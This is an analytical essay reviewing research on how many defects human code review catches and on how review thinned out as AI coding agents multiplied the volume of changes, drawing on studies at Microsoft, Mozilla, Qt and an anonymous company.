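The title "Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs" does not follow from the 15 per cent, which is a share of comments. The share of defects that reviewers catch also depends on how many defects the code contained, and the comments don't show that. Suppose 60 of 400 review comments, or 15 per cent, each point out a different real defect. The reviewers caught 75 per cent of the defects if the code contained 80, but only 10 per cent if it contained 600.

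The Entropic Thoughts post *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs* makes the same objection. It adds that if the reviews averaged four comments each, more than half would have included a comment about a defect. That holds only if the defect comments are spread fairly evenly. With 400 comments on 100 reviews, 60 reviews would have a defect comment if no review had more than one. If every review had exactly four comments and the defect comments fell at random, about 48 reviews would have at least one. The number would be lower still if the defect comments clustered on a few bad changes.

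The post also overstates its case when it says review finds an additional 60 per cent of defects for 15 per cent more time. The figure comes from a book published in 2003, so it can't describe the reviews that Microsoft studied a decade later.

The text of the Microsoft paper makes a weaker claim than its title. Czerwonka and colleagues write that reviews "often do not find functionality issues that should block a code submission", which could be true even if reviewers were perfect. If one change in ten contains a defect serious enough to block it, a reviewer who catches every one will find nothing to block in 90 reviews out of 100. The paper mainly addresses whether all those reviews are worth the time. That is a reasonable question, but answering it requires knowing how much harm the defects caught in the other ten reviews would have done.

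Google's case study reports reviewing hours and waiting times, which also don't measure how many defects review catches.

### Approved changes that later needed a fix

Another way to study review is to follow approved changes and see which ones introduce bugs. Kononenko, Baysal and colleagues did this in *Investigating Code Review Quality* (2015) for Mozilla, the open-source project behind the Firefox browser, where at least one reviewer must approve every change. After cleaning the data, they had 27,270 changes that entered the main code base in 2013, with 28,127 reviews. They concluded that 54.0 per cent of the reviews had missed a bug. The share was almost the same for the desktop browser (54.2 per cent) and the Android version (56.0 per cent).

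To link bugs to the changes that caused them, they used a method called SZZ, after the initials of its inventors. It has four steps:

1. Find the changes that fixed a bug. At Mozilla, the description of such a change includes the number of a bug report.
2. Compare the code before and after each fix, and list the lines that the fix removed or replaced.
3. Look up which earlier change last touched each of those lines.
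4. Discard any earlier change that entered the code after somebody reported the bug, since it can't have caused it. Label the rest as bug-inducing.

The researchers included fixes from the six months after 2013, so that changes made late in the year had some time to cause trouble.

SZZ can identify the wrong change as the source of a bug. In the online shop, the fix for the discount fault would alter the invoice program's copy of the rule. SZZ would then select the last edit to that line, perhaps made years earlier, instead of the checkout change that created the mismatch. SZZ also traces only lines that a fix changes or deletes, so it can't find the source of a bug whose fix only adds a missing check.

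Kononenko and colleagues checked 429 of the links by hand and found that 39 (9 per cent) were false because they rested on changes to formatting, comments or blank lines. Feature requests may have caused a larger error. Mozilla's tracking system, Bugzilla, holds both feature requests and bug reports without distinguishing them, so the researchers treated every change with a report number as a bug fix. If a programmer rewrote a correct line to add a feature, the earlier change to that line could count as buggy. The study doesn't estimate how often this happened.

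The 54 per cent is therefore probably too high, though SZZ also fails to trace some bugs, which lowers the figure. Kononenko and colleagues cite earlier studies that found 30 and 42 per cent of changes were buggy at Mozilla and 11 per cent at Eclipse, another open-source project.

Even an exact figure would not be enough to calculate a catch rate, which also depends on how many defects reviewers caught. The researchers matched each change to the last version that a reviewer had approved, so their count leaves out any defects that reviewers had already got the author to fix. Suppose 100 changes leave review with 54 defects in them. The catch rate is 10 per cent if reviewers had caught 6 others, and 75 per cent if they had caught 162.

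Comparisons within the project are more informative, because the method's errors probably affect most changes similarly. Mozilla requires a second, more senior "super review" for changes to core infrastructure. These changes were 12 to 14 percentage points less likely to need a later fix, after allowing for size and other factors, though developers may take more care with core code to begin with. Inexperienced reviewers and those with long queues approved more buggy changes. All the factors together explained only 12 to 17 per cent of the variation.

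### Review coverage and defects after release

If review removes defects, the parts of a program that get more of it should have fewer defects after release. McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014), in *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, tested this on two releases of Qt, a toolkit for building applications, and one release each of VTK and ITK, which process images. They calculated the review coverage of each program's components, which is the share of a component's changes that somebody had reviewed. They counted the defects that developers fixed in the six months after release, and used regression to control for other causes, such as a component's size and its earlier defects.

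Higher review coverage went with fewer defects in all four releases, but the link was statistically significant in only two, Qt 5.0 and VTK. The model for Qt 5.0 predicted at least one defect in a typical component if less than 60 per cent of its changes had been reviewed. The researchers rounded every positive prediction up to a whole number, so "one defect" could mean a prediction of 0.1, and 60 per cent may not mark a real threshold.

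Their counts also allow a cruder comparison, with no adjustment for size or history:

| Release | Fully reviewed components with defects | Other components with defects |
|---|---|---|
| Qt 5.0 | 222 of 1,201 (18%) | 32 of 138 (23%) |
| Qt 5.1 | 131 of 1,175 (11%) | 56 of 162 (35%) |
| VTK 5.10 | 1 of 8 (13%) | 14 of 162 (9%) |
| ITK 4.3 | 20 of 125 (16%) | 4 of 93 (4%) |

The large difference in Qt 5.1 favours review, but that is one of the releases where coverage dropped out of the adjusted model. In ITK the difference goes against review. Developers had reviewed all but 8 of ITK's 352 changes, so many of the 93 other components may not have changed at all, which would also explain why they had few defects. The effect of coverage evidently depends a good deal on how it is calculated.

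McIntosh and colleagues then looked only at fully reviewed components and asked how seriously people had taken the reviews. In all three releases they could test, components with more undiscussed changes had more defects. In Qt 5.0, the model predicted five defects in a component where at least 84 per cent of the changes had been approved only by their own authors. The claim that lax review leads to up to five extra defects per component comes from this prediction. It describes an extreme case in one release, a component where most changes had hardly been reviewed at all.

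Krutauz, Dey and colleagues (2020), in *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?*, repeated a later version of this analysis on the same Qt data. They also applied it to Google Chrome, where every change must be reviewed. The apparent effect of review changed from release to release and depended on which other factors they included in the models. Leaving out every measure of review hardly weakened the models. The share of variation explained fell from 62 to 61 per cent in Qt 5.0 and from 66 to 64 per cent in Qt 5.1. When they discussed this with McIntosh, he agreed that measures of review were unlikely to explain more than traditional ones such as a component's earlier defects.

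Krutauz and colleagues used a second kind of model to see how the factors affected one another, and found no direct link from review to later defects. Files with many past defects tended to be changed without discussion, and also to have more defects later. Suppose an old, badly written module produces ten defects in every release, and its maintainers have stopped discussing changes to it. In a regression that doesn't fully account for the module's history, the lack of discussion will appear to cause the defects.

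This is a good reason not to treat the five extra defects as an effect of poor review, but it doesn't show that review has no effect, because the studies contain very little unreviewed code to compare with. In Qt 5.0, for example, developers had reviewed 10,003 of 10,163 changes. Data like these can't show what would happen without review, although they may show whether the amount of review matters.

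### Experiments with planted flaws

Experiments avoid these problems because the researchers know which flaws the change contains. Most experiments on modern peer review have concerned security. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues, 2013), people reviewed web applications by hand for flaws that let an attacker insert commands into a database. Later researchers describe the reviewers' success as relatively low, and cite the study for the view that finding a flaw takes several reviewers.

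*Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021) describes a larger online experiment with 146 participants, most of them working developers. Each reviewed about 140 lines of Java code for managing employees' holidays, without knowing that the study was about security. The code accepted user input without checking it. In the version given to 80 randomly chosen participants, this allowed SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field meant for ordinary data. In the version given to the other 66, a user could gain by entering a negative number.

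Fifty-two of the reviewers whose code contained the SQL injection (65 per cent) found it, but only 14 of those whose code contained the negative-number flaw (21 per cent) found that. Both flaws have the same cause and a similar remedy, but SQL injection is a textbook example that many programmers recognize on sight. To spot the other flaw, reviewers had to imagine what a dishonest user might do.

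The researchers also planted an ordinary defect, a mishandled corner case, solely to check that participants were making an effort. Of the 146 reviewers, 76 (52 per cent) found it. This is the closest of these results to the rate at which a single reviewer catches an everyday defect.

Next, Braz and colleagues told participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and let those who had missed it look again. This time, 13 of the 28 who had missed the SQL injection found it, but only 7 of the 52 who had missed the negative number did. The remaining 60 people, 41 per cent of all participants, never found the flaw. Eight of those who missed the negative number thought the corner case was the vulnerability.

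The warning came after a first review, so some of the improvement may have come from reading the code twice. A second experiment, reported in *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022), avoided this by giving the instruction at the start. Its 150 participants reviewed 160 lines of Java for registering users on a website. The code had two flaws: it wrote passwords to a log file when an error occurred, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, which attackers can break quickly.

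Thirty-three randomly chosen participants got no special instructions, and 41 were told that the researchers were interested in security. The rest were told the same thing and also got a checklist. Of these, 35 got one with 22 questions, and 41 got one with seven questions, all relevant to the code.

| Instructions | Found passwords in log | Found MD5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 33 (3%) | 7 of 33 (21%) |
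| Look for security problems | 19 of 41 (46%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| Same, with long checklist | 16 of 35 (46%) | 20 of 35 (57%) |
| Same, with short checklist | 19 of 41 (46%) | 28 of 41 (68%) |

The checklists made no significant difference, even though both contained items pointing to the two flaws. Reviewers given a one-sentence instruction found 54 per cent of the flaws they could have found (127 of 234), between four and five times the 12 per cent (8 of 66) that uninstructed reviewers found. Braz and colleagues describe instructed reviewers as eight times more likely to find a flaw, but that figure is a ratio of odds, not of catch rates.

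When uninstructed reviewers were asked why they had missed the flaws, they often said they had been concentrating on something else, such as structure or readability, or didn't know enough about security. One had assumed that somebody else would do a separate security check. Similarly, in 10 interviews and a survey of 182 practitioners by Braz and Bacchelli (2022), most developers did not immediately mention security when describing what they look for in a review.

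Reminding reviewers to look for security problems every time takes almost no effort and is probably worth doing, but the benefit may be smaller than in the experiment. Participants who heard that the researchers were interested in security could guess that the code contained a flaw, whereas reviewers who see the same reminder on every pull request will soon learn that most changes have no security flaw. The researchers had also removed other known problems from the code, so they could not test whether looking for security flaws makes people overlook other kinds of defects.

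### What one approval is worth

In these experiments, a single reviewer without special instructions found an ordinary planted defect about half the time, and a security flaw between 3 and 65 per cent of the time, depending on the flaw. A single catch rate for code review is therefore misleading, since the same people reading the same code can often find one flaw and almost always miss another.

An approval from such a reviewer is fairly weak evidence that a change is sound. Suppose one change in five contains a defect, and the reviewer has an even chance of finding it and never rejects a sound change. Out of 100 changes, she stops 10 and approves 90, of which 10 are still defective, so her approval reduces the chance of a defect from 20 per cent to 11 per cent. If the defects are as hard to find as the negative number, she stops only about 4, and the chance falls to 16 or 17 per cent. If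 they are as hard to find as the passwords in a log file, it stays above 19 per cent.

More reviewers would help, but each would add less if the flaw is hard to see. If a team picked reviewers at random from people like those in the 2021 experiment and had them work separately, two reviewers would have a 77 per cent chance of finding the corner case between them. They would have a 38 per cent chance of finding the negative number, and the team would need ten reviewers to reach 90 per cent. Choosing someone who knows about the likely problem should work better than adding people at random. The one uninstructed reviewer who noticed the passwords in the log worked at a bank that warns its staff about logging passwords.

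The experiments may underestimate how many defects reviewers find when they know the code. The researchers wrote new code so that nobody would have an advantage, whereas most colleagues know at least something about the system they review. Czerwonka and colleagues report that programmers at Microsoft judged 33 per cent of comments on their code useful when the reviewer had never seen that part of the code, and 67 per cent when the reviewer was reviewing it for the third time. These figures measure usefulness rather than defects found, but a reviewer who knows what the code is for should do better on both.

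Other features of the experiments also make reviewers look more effective than they would be in practice. The changes were short, and everything reviewers needed to find the flaws was on the screen, whereas the diff in the invoice program never shows the discount rule. The researchers in both studies also removed participants who had not made a serious attempt, which a company can't do with its approvals. In the 2021 experiment, they excluded anyone who entered no comments, although reviewers commonly approve changes without comment in practice.

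None of these studies measured what share of the defects in real changes an ordinary reviewer catches during ordinary work. That would require knowing both how many defects reviewers caught and how many they missed. The Microsoft researchers counted only comments, and Kononenko and colleagues estimated only the misses. Krutauz and colleagues used Google's data on Chrome to study whether review explained differences between components, not how many defects it removed.

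A company or open-source project could estimate the catch rate more accurately by keeping every version of a change, counting the defects the author fixed because of a reviewer's comment, and adding those that people traced to the same change over the following year. If reviewers' comments led to 40 fixes and another 60 defects surfaced later, the catch rate would be at most 40 per cent. Mozilla's tracker already stores the earlier versions of each patch along with the reviews, so much of the extra work would be reading them and deciding which comments were about real defects.

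## How reading speed and change size limit a human reviewer

The reviewers who found an ordinary planted defect about half the time were each reading a single change of about 140 lines. A reviewer whose colleagues run several coding agents may receive thousands of lines a day. She has less time for each line, so she checks for fewer possible errors. In the online shop, she might confirm that the new comparison includes orders of exactly 100 euros without searching for other copies of the rule.

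Long changes are hard to review even when the reviewer has enough time. To notice that two files are inconsistent, she has to remember the first while she reads the second. *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment in which reviewers with more working memory (the capacity to hold information in mind during a task) were better at finding defects spread over several places in the code. Working memory made much less difference for other defects. Long changes may therefore interfere most with finding the defects that tests on single files also tend to miss.

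### Reading speed

A common recommendation is to read no more than 200 lines of code an hour. *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) provides the best-known evidence for it. The study analysed two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246, from a course in the Personal Software Process, which teaches programmers to measure and improve their own work. At 200 lines an hour or slower, reviews found more than half of the defects in code and nearly two thirds of those in designs. Speed still made a difference after the study accounted for the programmers' ability.

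But these programmers were reviewing their own work, and they did it before compiling, so the totals probably include typing slips that a compiler would have caught. "More than half" is therefore not a catch rate for a colleague reading a pull request. The difference between fast and slow readers is more useful.

Paulk (2005) reports that difference in his doctoral thesis, *An Empirical Study of Process Discipline and Software Quality*, using data from the same course. In 613 reviews of C programs, those at 200 lines an hour or slower found 52 per cent of the defects on average, and faster ones found 42 per cent. In 330 reviews of C++ programs, the figures were 53 and 44 per cent. Whether a review kept to the limit explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in results, so a fast review could easily find a larger share of the defects than a slow one.

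Paulk took the limit of 200 lines an hour from existing advice on inspections, which recommended about 100. He found no speed at which results suddenly got worse. In his regressions, each extra hour spent on a thousand lines was associated with finding another 2 to 4 percentage points of the defects. Slowing down from 200 lines an hour to 100 takes five extra hours per thousand lines, which would add 10 to 20 points if the relationship held that far. However, the programmers chose their own speed, and conscientious ones may read slowly and also find more defects for other reasons.

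Paulk also looked at 162 formal inspections by an organisation that maintained a high-reliability system. Inspections faster than the organisation's limit of 250 lines an hour found 72 per cent of the defects on average, and slower ones found 61 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. The teams may have slowed down for difficult code, which would hide a benefit of reading slowly. Still, the evidence that slower reading finds more defects comes mainly from individuals checking small programs they had written themselves.

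### The Cisco study

In 2006 SmartBear, which sells code review software, published a study of reviews that were closer to modern peer review. Its founder, Jason Cohen, told the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's that 50 developers at Cisco had done 2,500 reviews over ten months, without meetings and using SmartBear's tool. The company had an interest in showing that lightweight reviews work, and in publishing rules that its software could help people follow.

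An article on the website CM Crossroads about the study recommends reviewing no more than 200 lines at a time if possible, and never more than 400, and reading fewer than 500 lines an hour. On his blog, Conley quotes the study's finding that reviewers who read fewer than 400 lines an hour found more defects than average, while those who read more than 450 found fewer than average in 87 per cent of cases.

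"More defects" here means more defects found per thousand lines, which SmartBear called defect density. Density depends on how many defects the code contained as well as how many the reviewer noticed. Suppose one change renames something throughout 1,000 lines, another rewrites 100 lines of payment code, and each contains two defects. A reviewer who found all four would have a density of 2 per thousand lines for the long change and 20 for the short one. She could also reasonably read the renaming much faster, so long, fast reviews would look ineffective even though she had missed nothing.

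Guides based on the study sometimes state that a reviewer who follows its limits will find 70 to 90 per cent of the defects. Defect density can't support that claim because it leaves out the defects that reviewers missed. Conley doubted the study's apparent assumption that every reviewer finds defects at the same steady rate for about an hour. He expected the rate to depend on the reviewer's experience and the quality of the code.

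The limits from the Cisco and programming-course studies differ by a factor of two or more, and neither study tested its limit by assigning people to read at different speeds. Two hundred lines an hour is a reasonable planning figure for careful reading, but there is no known threshold between 200 and 250.

### Long changes and unfamiliar code

At Microsoft, Czerwonka and colleagues found that reviewers gave noticeably less useful feedback when a change had 20 or more files or when they had not reviewed the code before. Both effects could matter more with agents, which can edit many files in parts of the system the available reviewer doesn't know.

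The order in which people read files may be part of the problem with long changes. Review tools usually list files alphabetically, and many reviewers start at the top. In 219,476 pull requests from 138 Java projects, Fregnan and colleagues found that files further down the list got fewer comments, even after controlling for the number of changed lines and for test files, which tend to come last.

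To find out whether reviewers also miss more defects there, the researchers gave 106 people, mostly software developers, a change with five files of 44 to 63 lines each. The first and last files each contained one of two defects, in random order. One was a corner case in a discount rule, where customers at membership level 2 didn't get their 10 per cent discount. The other was a missing instruction that made the program charge the wrong shipping cost for Britain.

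| Defect | Found when in the first file | Found when in the last file |
|---|---|---|
| Corner case in the discount | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Wrong shipping cost | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

Across both defects, participants found 57 per cent of those in the first file and 40 per cent of those in the last. Only the difference for the discount defect was statistically significant. Participants had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. The paper's headline figure of 64 per cent is the reduction in the odds of finding the discount defect, not in the share of participants who found it.

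The change was only about 250 lines, well within SmartBear's maximum of 400. Fregnan and colleagues expected a stronger effect in longer changes but didn't test any because they thought too many participants would give up. Nearly three quarters of the participants believed the position of the discount defect had made no difference. A reviewer who doesn't notice her attention fading is unlikely to go back and reread the last files.

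Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) looked for the same effects in 330,343 pull requests of 2 to 30 files in *Does Order Matter?* Each additional file lowered the odds that a given file would receive a comment by 8.7 per cent. If a file in a two-file pull request has a 30 per cent chance of a comment, a file in a 20-file pull request has a chance of about 8 per cent. The larger pull request would still have more commented files on average (1.5 compared with 0.6), but it would also have far more files without a comment, though some of those may not have needed one.

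Rahman and colleagues' results on defects are harder to use. They counted a file as buggy if the next pull request to change it did so as part of a bug fix, which doesn't show that the earlier change caused the bug. By this measure, the share of buggy files rose only from 56.7 per cent in first position to 61.5 per cent in thirtieth. It was above 60 per cent in pull requests of two or three files and 35 per cent in those of ten. They suggest that very small changes give reviewers too little context. Another possibility is that small pull requests more often touch files that need repeated fixes.

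### How much a team can read

A team's capacity for careful review is easy to calculate:

changes read per day = reviewers × hours each × lines per hour ÷ lines per change

Five reviewers who each read 200 lines an hour for two hours a day can read 2,000 lines a day, or 20 changes if the average change has 100 lines.

Agents can far exceed this. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents translated Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which owns it and made the model he used. The original had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. At 200 lines an hour, one person would need about 2,680 hours to read that much code, or six years at two hours per working day.

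The resulting pull request was larger, adding more than a million lines. Reading a million lines would take 5,000 hours, or more than 11 years at the same pace. Finishing in the 11 days the translation took would have required 57 people reading for eight hours a day. At their fastest, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, and a careful reader would have needed six and a half hours to read that many.

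Nobody tried to read all the code. Two AI reviewers examined every line, and Sumner watched the agents' output and changed their instructions when he found problems. He also relied on tests containing a million checks, which the team could reuse because they were written in neither the old version's language nor the new one's. Willison (2026) later found the names of 563 Rust files inside his copy of Claude Code, which suggests the new version was already running on many people's computers.

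Translating a program suits this approach unusually well because the old program shows what the new one should do. Most changes are meant to alter what a program does, so they have no such reference.

Many small changes can overwhelm reviewers too. Anthropic reported 30,000 changes a day. Reviewing each for ten minutes would take 5,000 hours a day, or 2,500 reviewers working two hours each. At 200 lines an hour, a reviewer can read only 33 lines in ten minutes. The pull requests in OpenAI's experiment averaged nearly 700 lines and would have taken about three and a half hours each at that rate.

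### When changes arrive faster than people can read them

If agents raise the number of changes from 20 to 30 a day, the five reviewers can let the queue grow, read faster, or stop reading some of the changes.

Letting the review queue grow keeps the catch rate up but delays the work. The backlog shows in the number of open pull requests and how long they have been waiting. A team that tracks only the wait times of merged changes will notice the problem late, because a change stuck in the queue isn't counted until it merges.

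Reading faster is harder to detect because waiting times stay short and every change has an approval. To get through 30 changes, the reviewers have to read 300 lines an hour instead of 200. The signs are less time spent on each line and fewer comments per thousand lines, followed by more bug fixes in approved code. But comments also become rarer when authors write better code, and most tools record when a reviewer approved a change but not how long she spent reading it.

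If a team openly stops reading some changes, the share merged without human approval rises. But when reviewers approve changes they haven't opened, or skip the last files in long ones, the records look the same as for a proper review. Rahman and colleagues propose that review tools show which files a reviewer has opened, though a reviewer could still open a file without reading it.

Paulk's averages allow a rough comparison. Suppose the day's 3,000 lines contain 30 defects, and reviewers catch 52 per cent of the defects in code they read at 200 lines an hour and 42 per cent at 300:

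| Response | Lines accepted | Defects found | Defects that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let a third of the changes wait | 2,000 | 10.4 | 9.6 |
| Read everything at 300 lines an hour | 3,000 | 12.6 | 17.4 |
| Skip a third of the changes at random | 3,000 | 10.4 | 19.6 |
| Skip the safest third, containing 3 defects | 3,000 | 14.0 | 16.0 |

On these assumptions, reading every change in a hurry is better than reading two thirds of them carefully and skipping a random third. Skipping a third is better only if the team can pick one that contains fewer than about 6 of the 30 defects, so any policy based on risk tiers has to meet that condition.

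The comparison would change at a much higher volume. Paulk's 42 per cent is an average for everyone who read faster than 200 lines an hour, and it can't hold at every speed. If agents tripled the original volume, reviewers would have to read 600 lines an hour, and at some point they would be approving code they had barely seen. Choosing well what to skip would then matter more. Letting the queue grow would be the only option that kept defects out in the meantime, but the queue would grow by 4,000 lines a day, so the team would soon have to slow the agents down.

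### Whether good reviewers read every line

Critics of this arithmetic reply that good reviewers have always read the risky parts of a change closely and skimmed the rest. They argue that dividing lines by hours therefore overstates how much reading a team needs, and that the team can reduce that reading further with smaller changes, better tests and clearer descriptions.

Reviewers don't all read a change from top to bottom. *Not One to Rule Them All* (2025) examined the order of review comments on GitHub and, according to Rahman and colleagues, found that reviewers departed from alphabetical file order 44.6 per cent of the time. They often started with the largest edits, the files that best matched the description, or the tests. In an earlier survey by Rahman and colleagues, only 10.2 per cent of 1,355 developers thought alphabetical order was best.

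*Peer Review on Open-Source Software Projects* (Rigby, German and colleagues, 2014) reports that few companies used formal inspections, which required slow, complete reading, because developers and organisations complained about the time and cost. So a reviewer who skims part of an agent's change is doing what many reviewers already did with their colleagues' changes.

Reviewers are selective, but this evidence doesn't show that they choose well. A reviewer who starts with the largest edit may miss a one-line change to a password setting. In Fregnan and colleagues' experiment, participants found the discount defect less often when its file came last, although only the file's name and position had changed. So how well they checked the file depended partly on its place in the list, not only on its risk.

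Smaller changes should help reviewers concentrate, but they don't reduce the total amount of code to read. Reviewers also have to work out what each change is for. If reading 500 lines takes 150 minutes and working out the purpose of each change takes five, the total is 155 minutes for one change of 500 lines and 175 for five changes of 100. Splitting a change can therefore help reviewers catch a larger share of errors, but it doesn't let a team read more lines. It can also separate two edits that need to be read together, so that no reviewer sees the conflict between them.

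Better tests can make up for some hurried reading. If a reviewer's catch rate falls from 52 to 42 per cent, tests that used to catch half of the defects the reviewer missed would have to catch about 59 per cent to let through the same number. That seems achievable for many teams, and the Bun translation shows how much very thorough tests can do. But it works only if the tests aren't based on the same misunderstandings as the agent's code.

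The evidence for clearer descriptions is weaker. SmartBear's study looked at whether authors should annotate their code before review to explain how the changes were organised and why. If reviewers find fewer defects in annotated code, the result is hard to interpret, because the authors may have corrected their own mistakes while writing the notes, or the notes may have persuaded reviewers that the code was right.

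Agents can easily produce long explanations, and a good one could save a reviewer much of the time she spends working out what a change is for. But she can rely on it only if she knows it is complete. The pull request for the shop's discount rule described the checkout page clearly and accurately, but the description would have given her no reason to open the invoice program.

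## What happened to human review once agents wrote the code

When agents write more code than a team can read, human review can weaken in three ways. A change may enter the shared code without anyone looking at it, a reviewer may look too briefly to notice much, or the only person who reads it may be the developer who prompted the agent. The online shop's faulty discount change could get through in any of these ways, but the remedies differ. A rule requiring human approval would prevent only the first, because a quick glance would satisfy it, and the developer's own approval might too.

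### A company that set out to double its output

The most detailed evidence comes from a mid-sized software company that gave researchers its records on condition of anonymity. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company set no limit on their spending on AI tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, July 2026, revised November 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests there from January 2024 to April 2026.

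They compared each developer's monthly output before and after she started using AI, then adjusted for the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI had not changed. Comparing users with non-users would have been misleading, because the early users had already been opening far more pull requests. If a developer's output rose by 50 per cent while that of those colleagues rose by 10 per cent, the estimated effect of AI would be 1.5 ÷ 1.1, a rise of about 36 per cent. This estimate is right only if her output would have changed by the same proportion as theirs had she not started using AI. Output was flat in the months before developers adopted AI, which supports the assumption, but some may have changed how they worked for other reasons in the month they adopted it.

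The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The main estimate by He and colleagues is that AI accounted for a rise of about 46 per cent by then, of which only about 12 per cent came when a developer started using it and the rest built up with use. Two stricter methods put the average effect at 14 and 18 per cent, but neither result was statistically significant at the usual level. For review, the volume matters more than the cause. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces.

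By the end, the company labelled about 90 per cent of its pull requests as AI-written. The number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer had roughly doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person other than the author fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The share with an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent, overtaking human review within months of the announcement.

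Those shares hide how much the amounts changed. If they refer to the same periods as the growth in volume, then for every 100 pull requests in early 2025 the company handled roughly these numbers:

| Human review | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

Reviewers commented on about two thirds more pull requests than before. But people approved most of the additional ones without comment or didn't review them at all, and the number without human review rose about ninefold, to 99. Some of those had no human reader, and for others the developer who prompted the agent may have read every line, but the company's records don't distinguish the two cases.

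It is harder to say how many of the silent approvals were hasty. The median reviewer's silent approvals roughly doubled, while she kept commenting on about three pull requests a month. If she had read as closely as before and the code had been just as faulty, she should have found more to comment on. But the AI reviewers may have raised the obvious points before she arrived. AI-written changes also drew about 9 per cent more human comments than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, and took about 20 per cent longer from the first human review to the merge. So reviewers don't seem to have approved AI-written code more readily than people's. The volume of changes is a likelier reason for the lighter review, since He and colleagues found lighter review across the company.

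Waiting times support this. At the peak in 2025, the slowest tenth of changes took at least 66 hours from start to finish, and the figure then fell. But among changes that a person commented on, the same measure peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026, compared with about 63 before the surge. Late in the study, the company also began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval. The overall wait fell because fewer changes went through the slower human review.

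The share of pull requests that undid an earlier one fell slightly. Each developer's reverts rose to 1.4 times their earlier number, while all pull requests rose to 1.8 times. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though they accept that many problems don't lead to a revert. The figures don't show which changes were reverted, so we can't tell from them whether changes that no person had reviewed failed more often.

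The researchers also applied the before-and-after design to parts of the review process. After developers started using AI, they gave more reviews, and their approvals without comments rose faster than their reviews with comments. Their own changes took roughly 12 per cent longer to review on average. But the figures for load per reviewer and the share of changes reviewed track one company over time, without comparing it to a similar company that didn't use agents. He and colleagues expected the company to be an unusually favourable case for AI, and other companies may see less growth and less pressure on reviewers.

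### What reviewers say about their own work

Records can't show whether a reviewer felt rushed, but a survey can. In July and August 2026, Newman and colleagues surveyed developers at a large multinational company where nearly everyone had some experience of AI review, after interviewing 24 people there, most of whom had heavy review loads. Of the 2,590 survey participants, only those who had worked before AI-assisted coding compared the two periods. Between about 240 and 320 people answered most of these questions:

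| Change since AI-assisted coding | Yes | The opposite |
|---|---|---|
| More changes that are too large | 60% | 13% |
| Harder to keep up with the volume | 56% | 22% |
| More mentally drained by review | 56% | 24% |
| Less patience and focus for review | 53% | 19% |
| More often less thorough than they wanted | 47% | 19% |
| More pressure to review faster | 42% | 13% |

One interviewee said of hurried authors that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". This is good evidence that people review code more briefly than they used to, at least by their own account, but it doesn't mean that hasty reviews are now the norm. Asked about their current work, 35 per cent of respondents said they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted at least half the time.

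The survey found no clear rise in changes being merged without review by someone who had wanted to review them. Of the respondents, 19 per cent saw this more often and 14 per cent saw it less often. But Newman and colleagues invited only people who had posted a comment in the previous six weeks, so anyone who had stopped reviewing, or who approved every change without commenting, was unlikely to be invited.

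Developers who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up. One interviewee said he wrote his review agent when he realised that reviewing could fill eight hours a day. Yet 78 per cent of those asked said AI had improved the quality of their reviews, 4 per cent said it had made them worse, and 68 per cent said it had made them faster.

These answers are compatible, because if AI cuts the time for each change by 20 per cent while the number of changes rises by 50 per cent, the reviewer still has 20 per cent more work. The improvement in quality is harder to assess, because nobody measured how many defects the reviewers found with and without AI. 46 per cent of the reviewers also worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after they had relied on AI.

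A smaller survey similarly found that many people review code without fully understanding it. LeadDev, which runs conferences for engineering leaders, questioned 377 engineers and managers in the United States and Europe. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and stands to gain if companies think their reviewers are overwhelmed. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports that 82 per cent said developers still manually reviewed most or all AI-generated code before merging it, which does little to support the idea that reviewers are overwhelmed. But 58 per cent said they understood the intent of the code without every detail, and another 11 per cent said they mostly checked that it ran and passed its tests.

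The same survey found that 47 per cent of respondents' organisations relied on coding agents to review the code those agents had written. Only 22 per cent of respondents said theirs tracked escaped defects, so most organisations would struggle to tell whether lighter human review was doing harm.

### Open-source changes with no recorded review

The first figures from open source look much worse than the company's. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars (a star is roughly a user's bookmark). They found no recorded review for 61 per cent. Another 23 per cent had comments only from AI reviewers, which leaves 16 per cent in which a person visibly took part. But they counted any pull request without comments as unreviewed, so the 61 per cent may include code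 that a maintainer read closely and approved without commenting.

Most of the apparent neglect of agent-written code also disappears when agents and humans are compared within the same projects. In projects for which Duma and colleagues had pull requests from both, people visibly took part in 30.1 per cent of the agents' and 30.8 per cent of the humans'. Subtracting these projects from the total leaves a group in which about 74 per cent of agent-written pull requests had no recorded review, compared with 29 per cent in the projects with both. Review habits evidently differ a great deal between projects, whoever writes the code.

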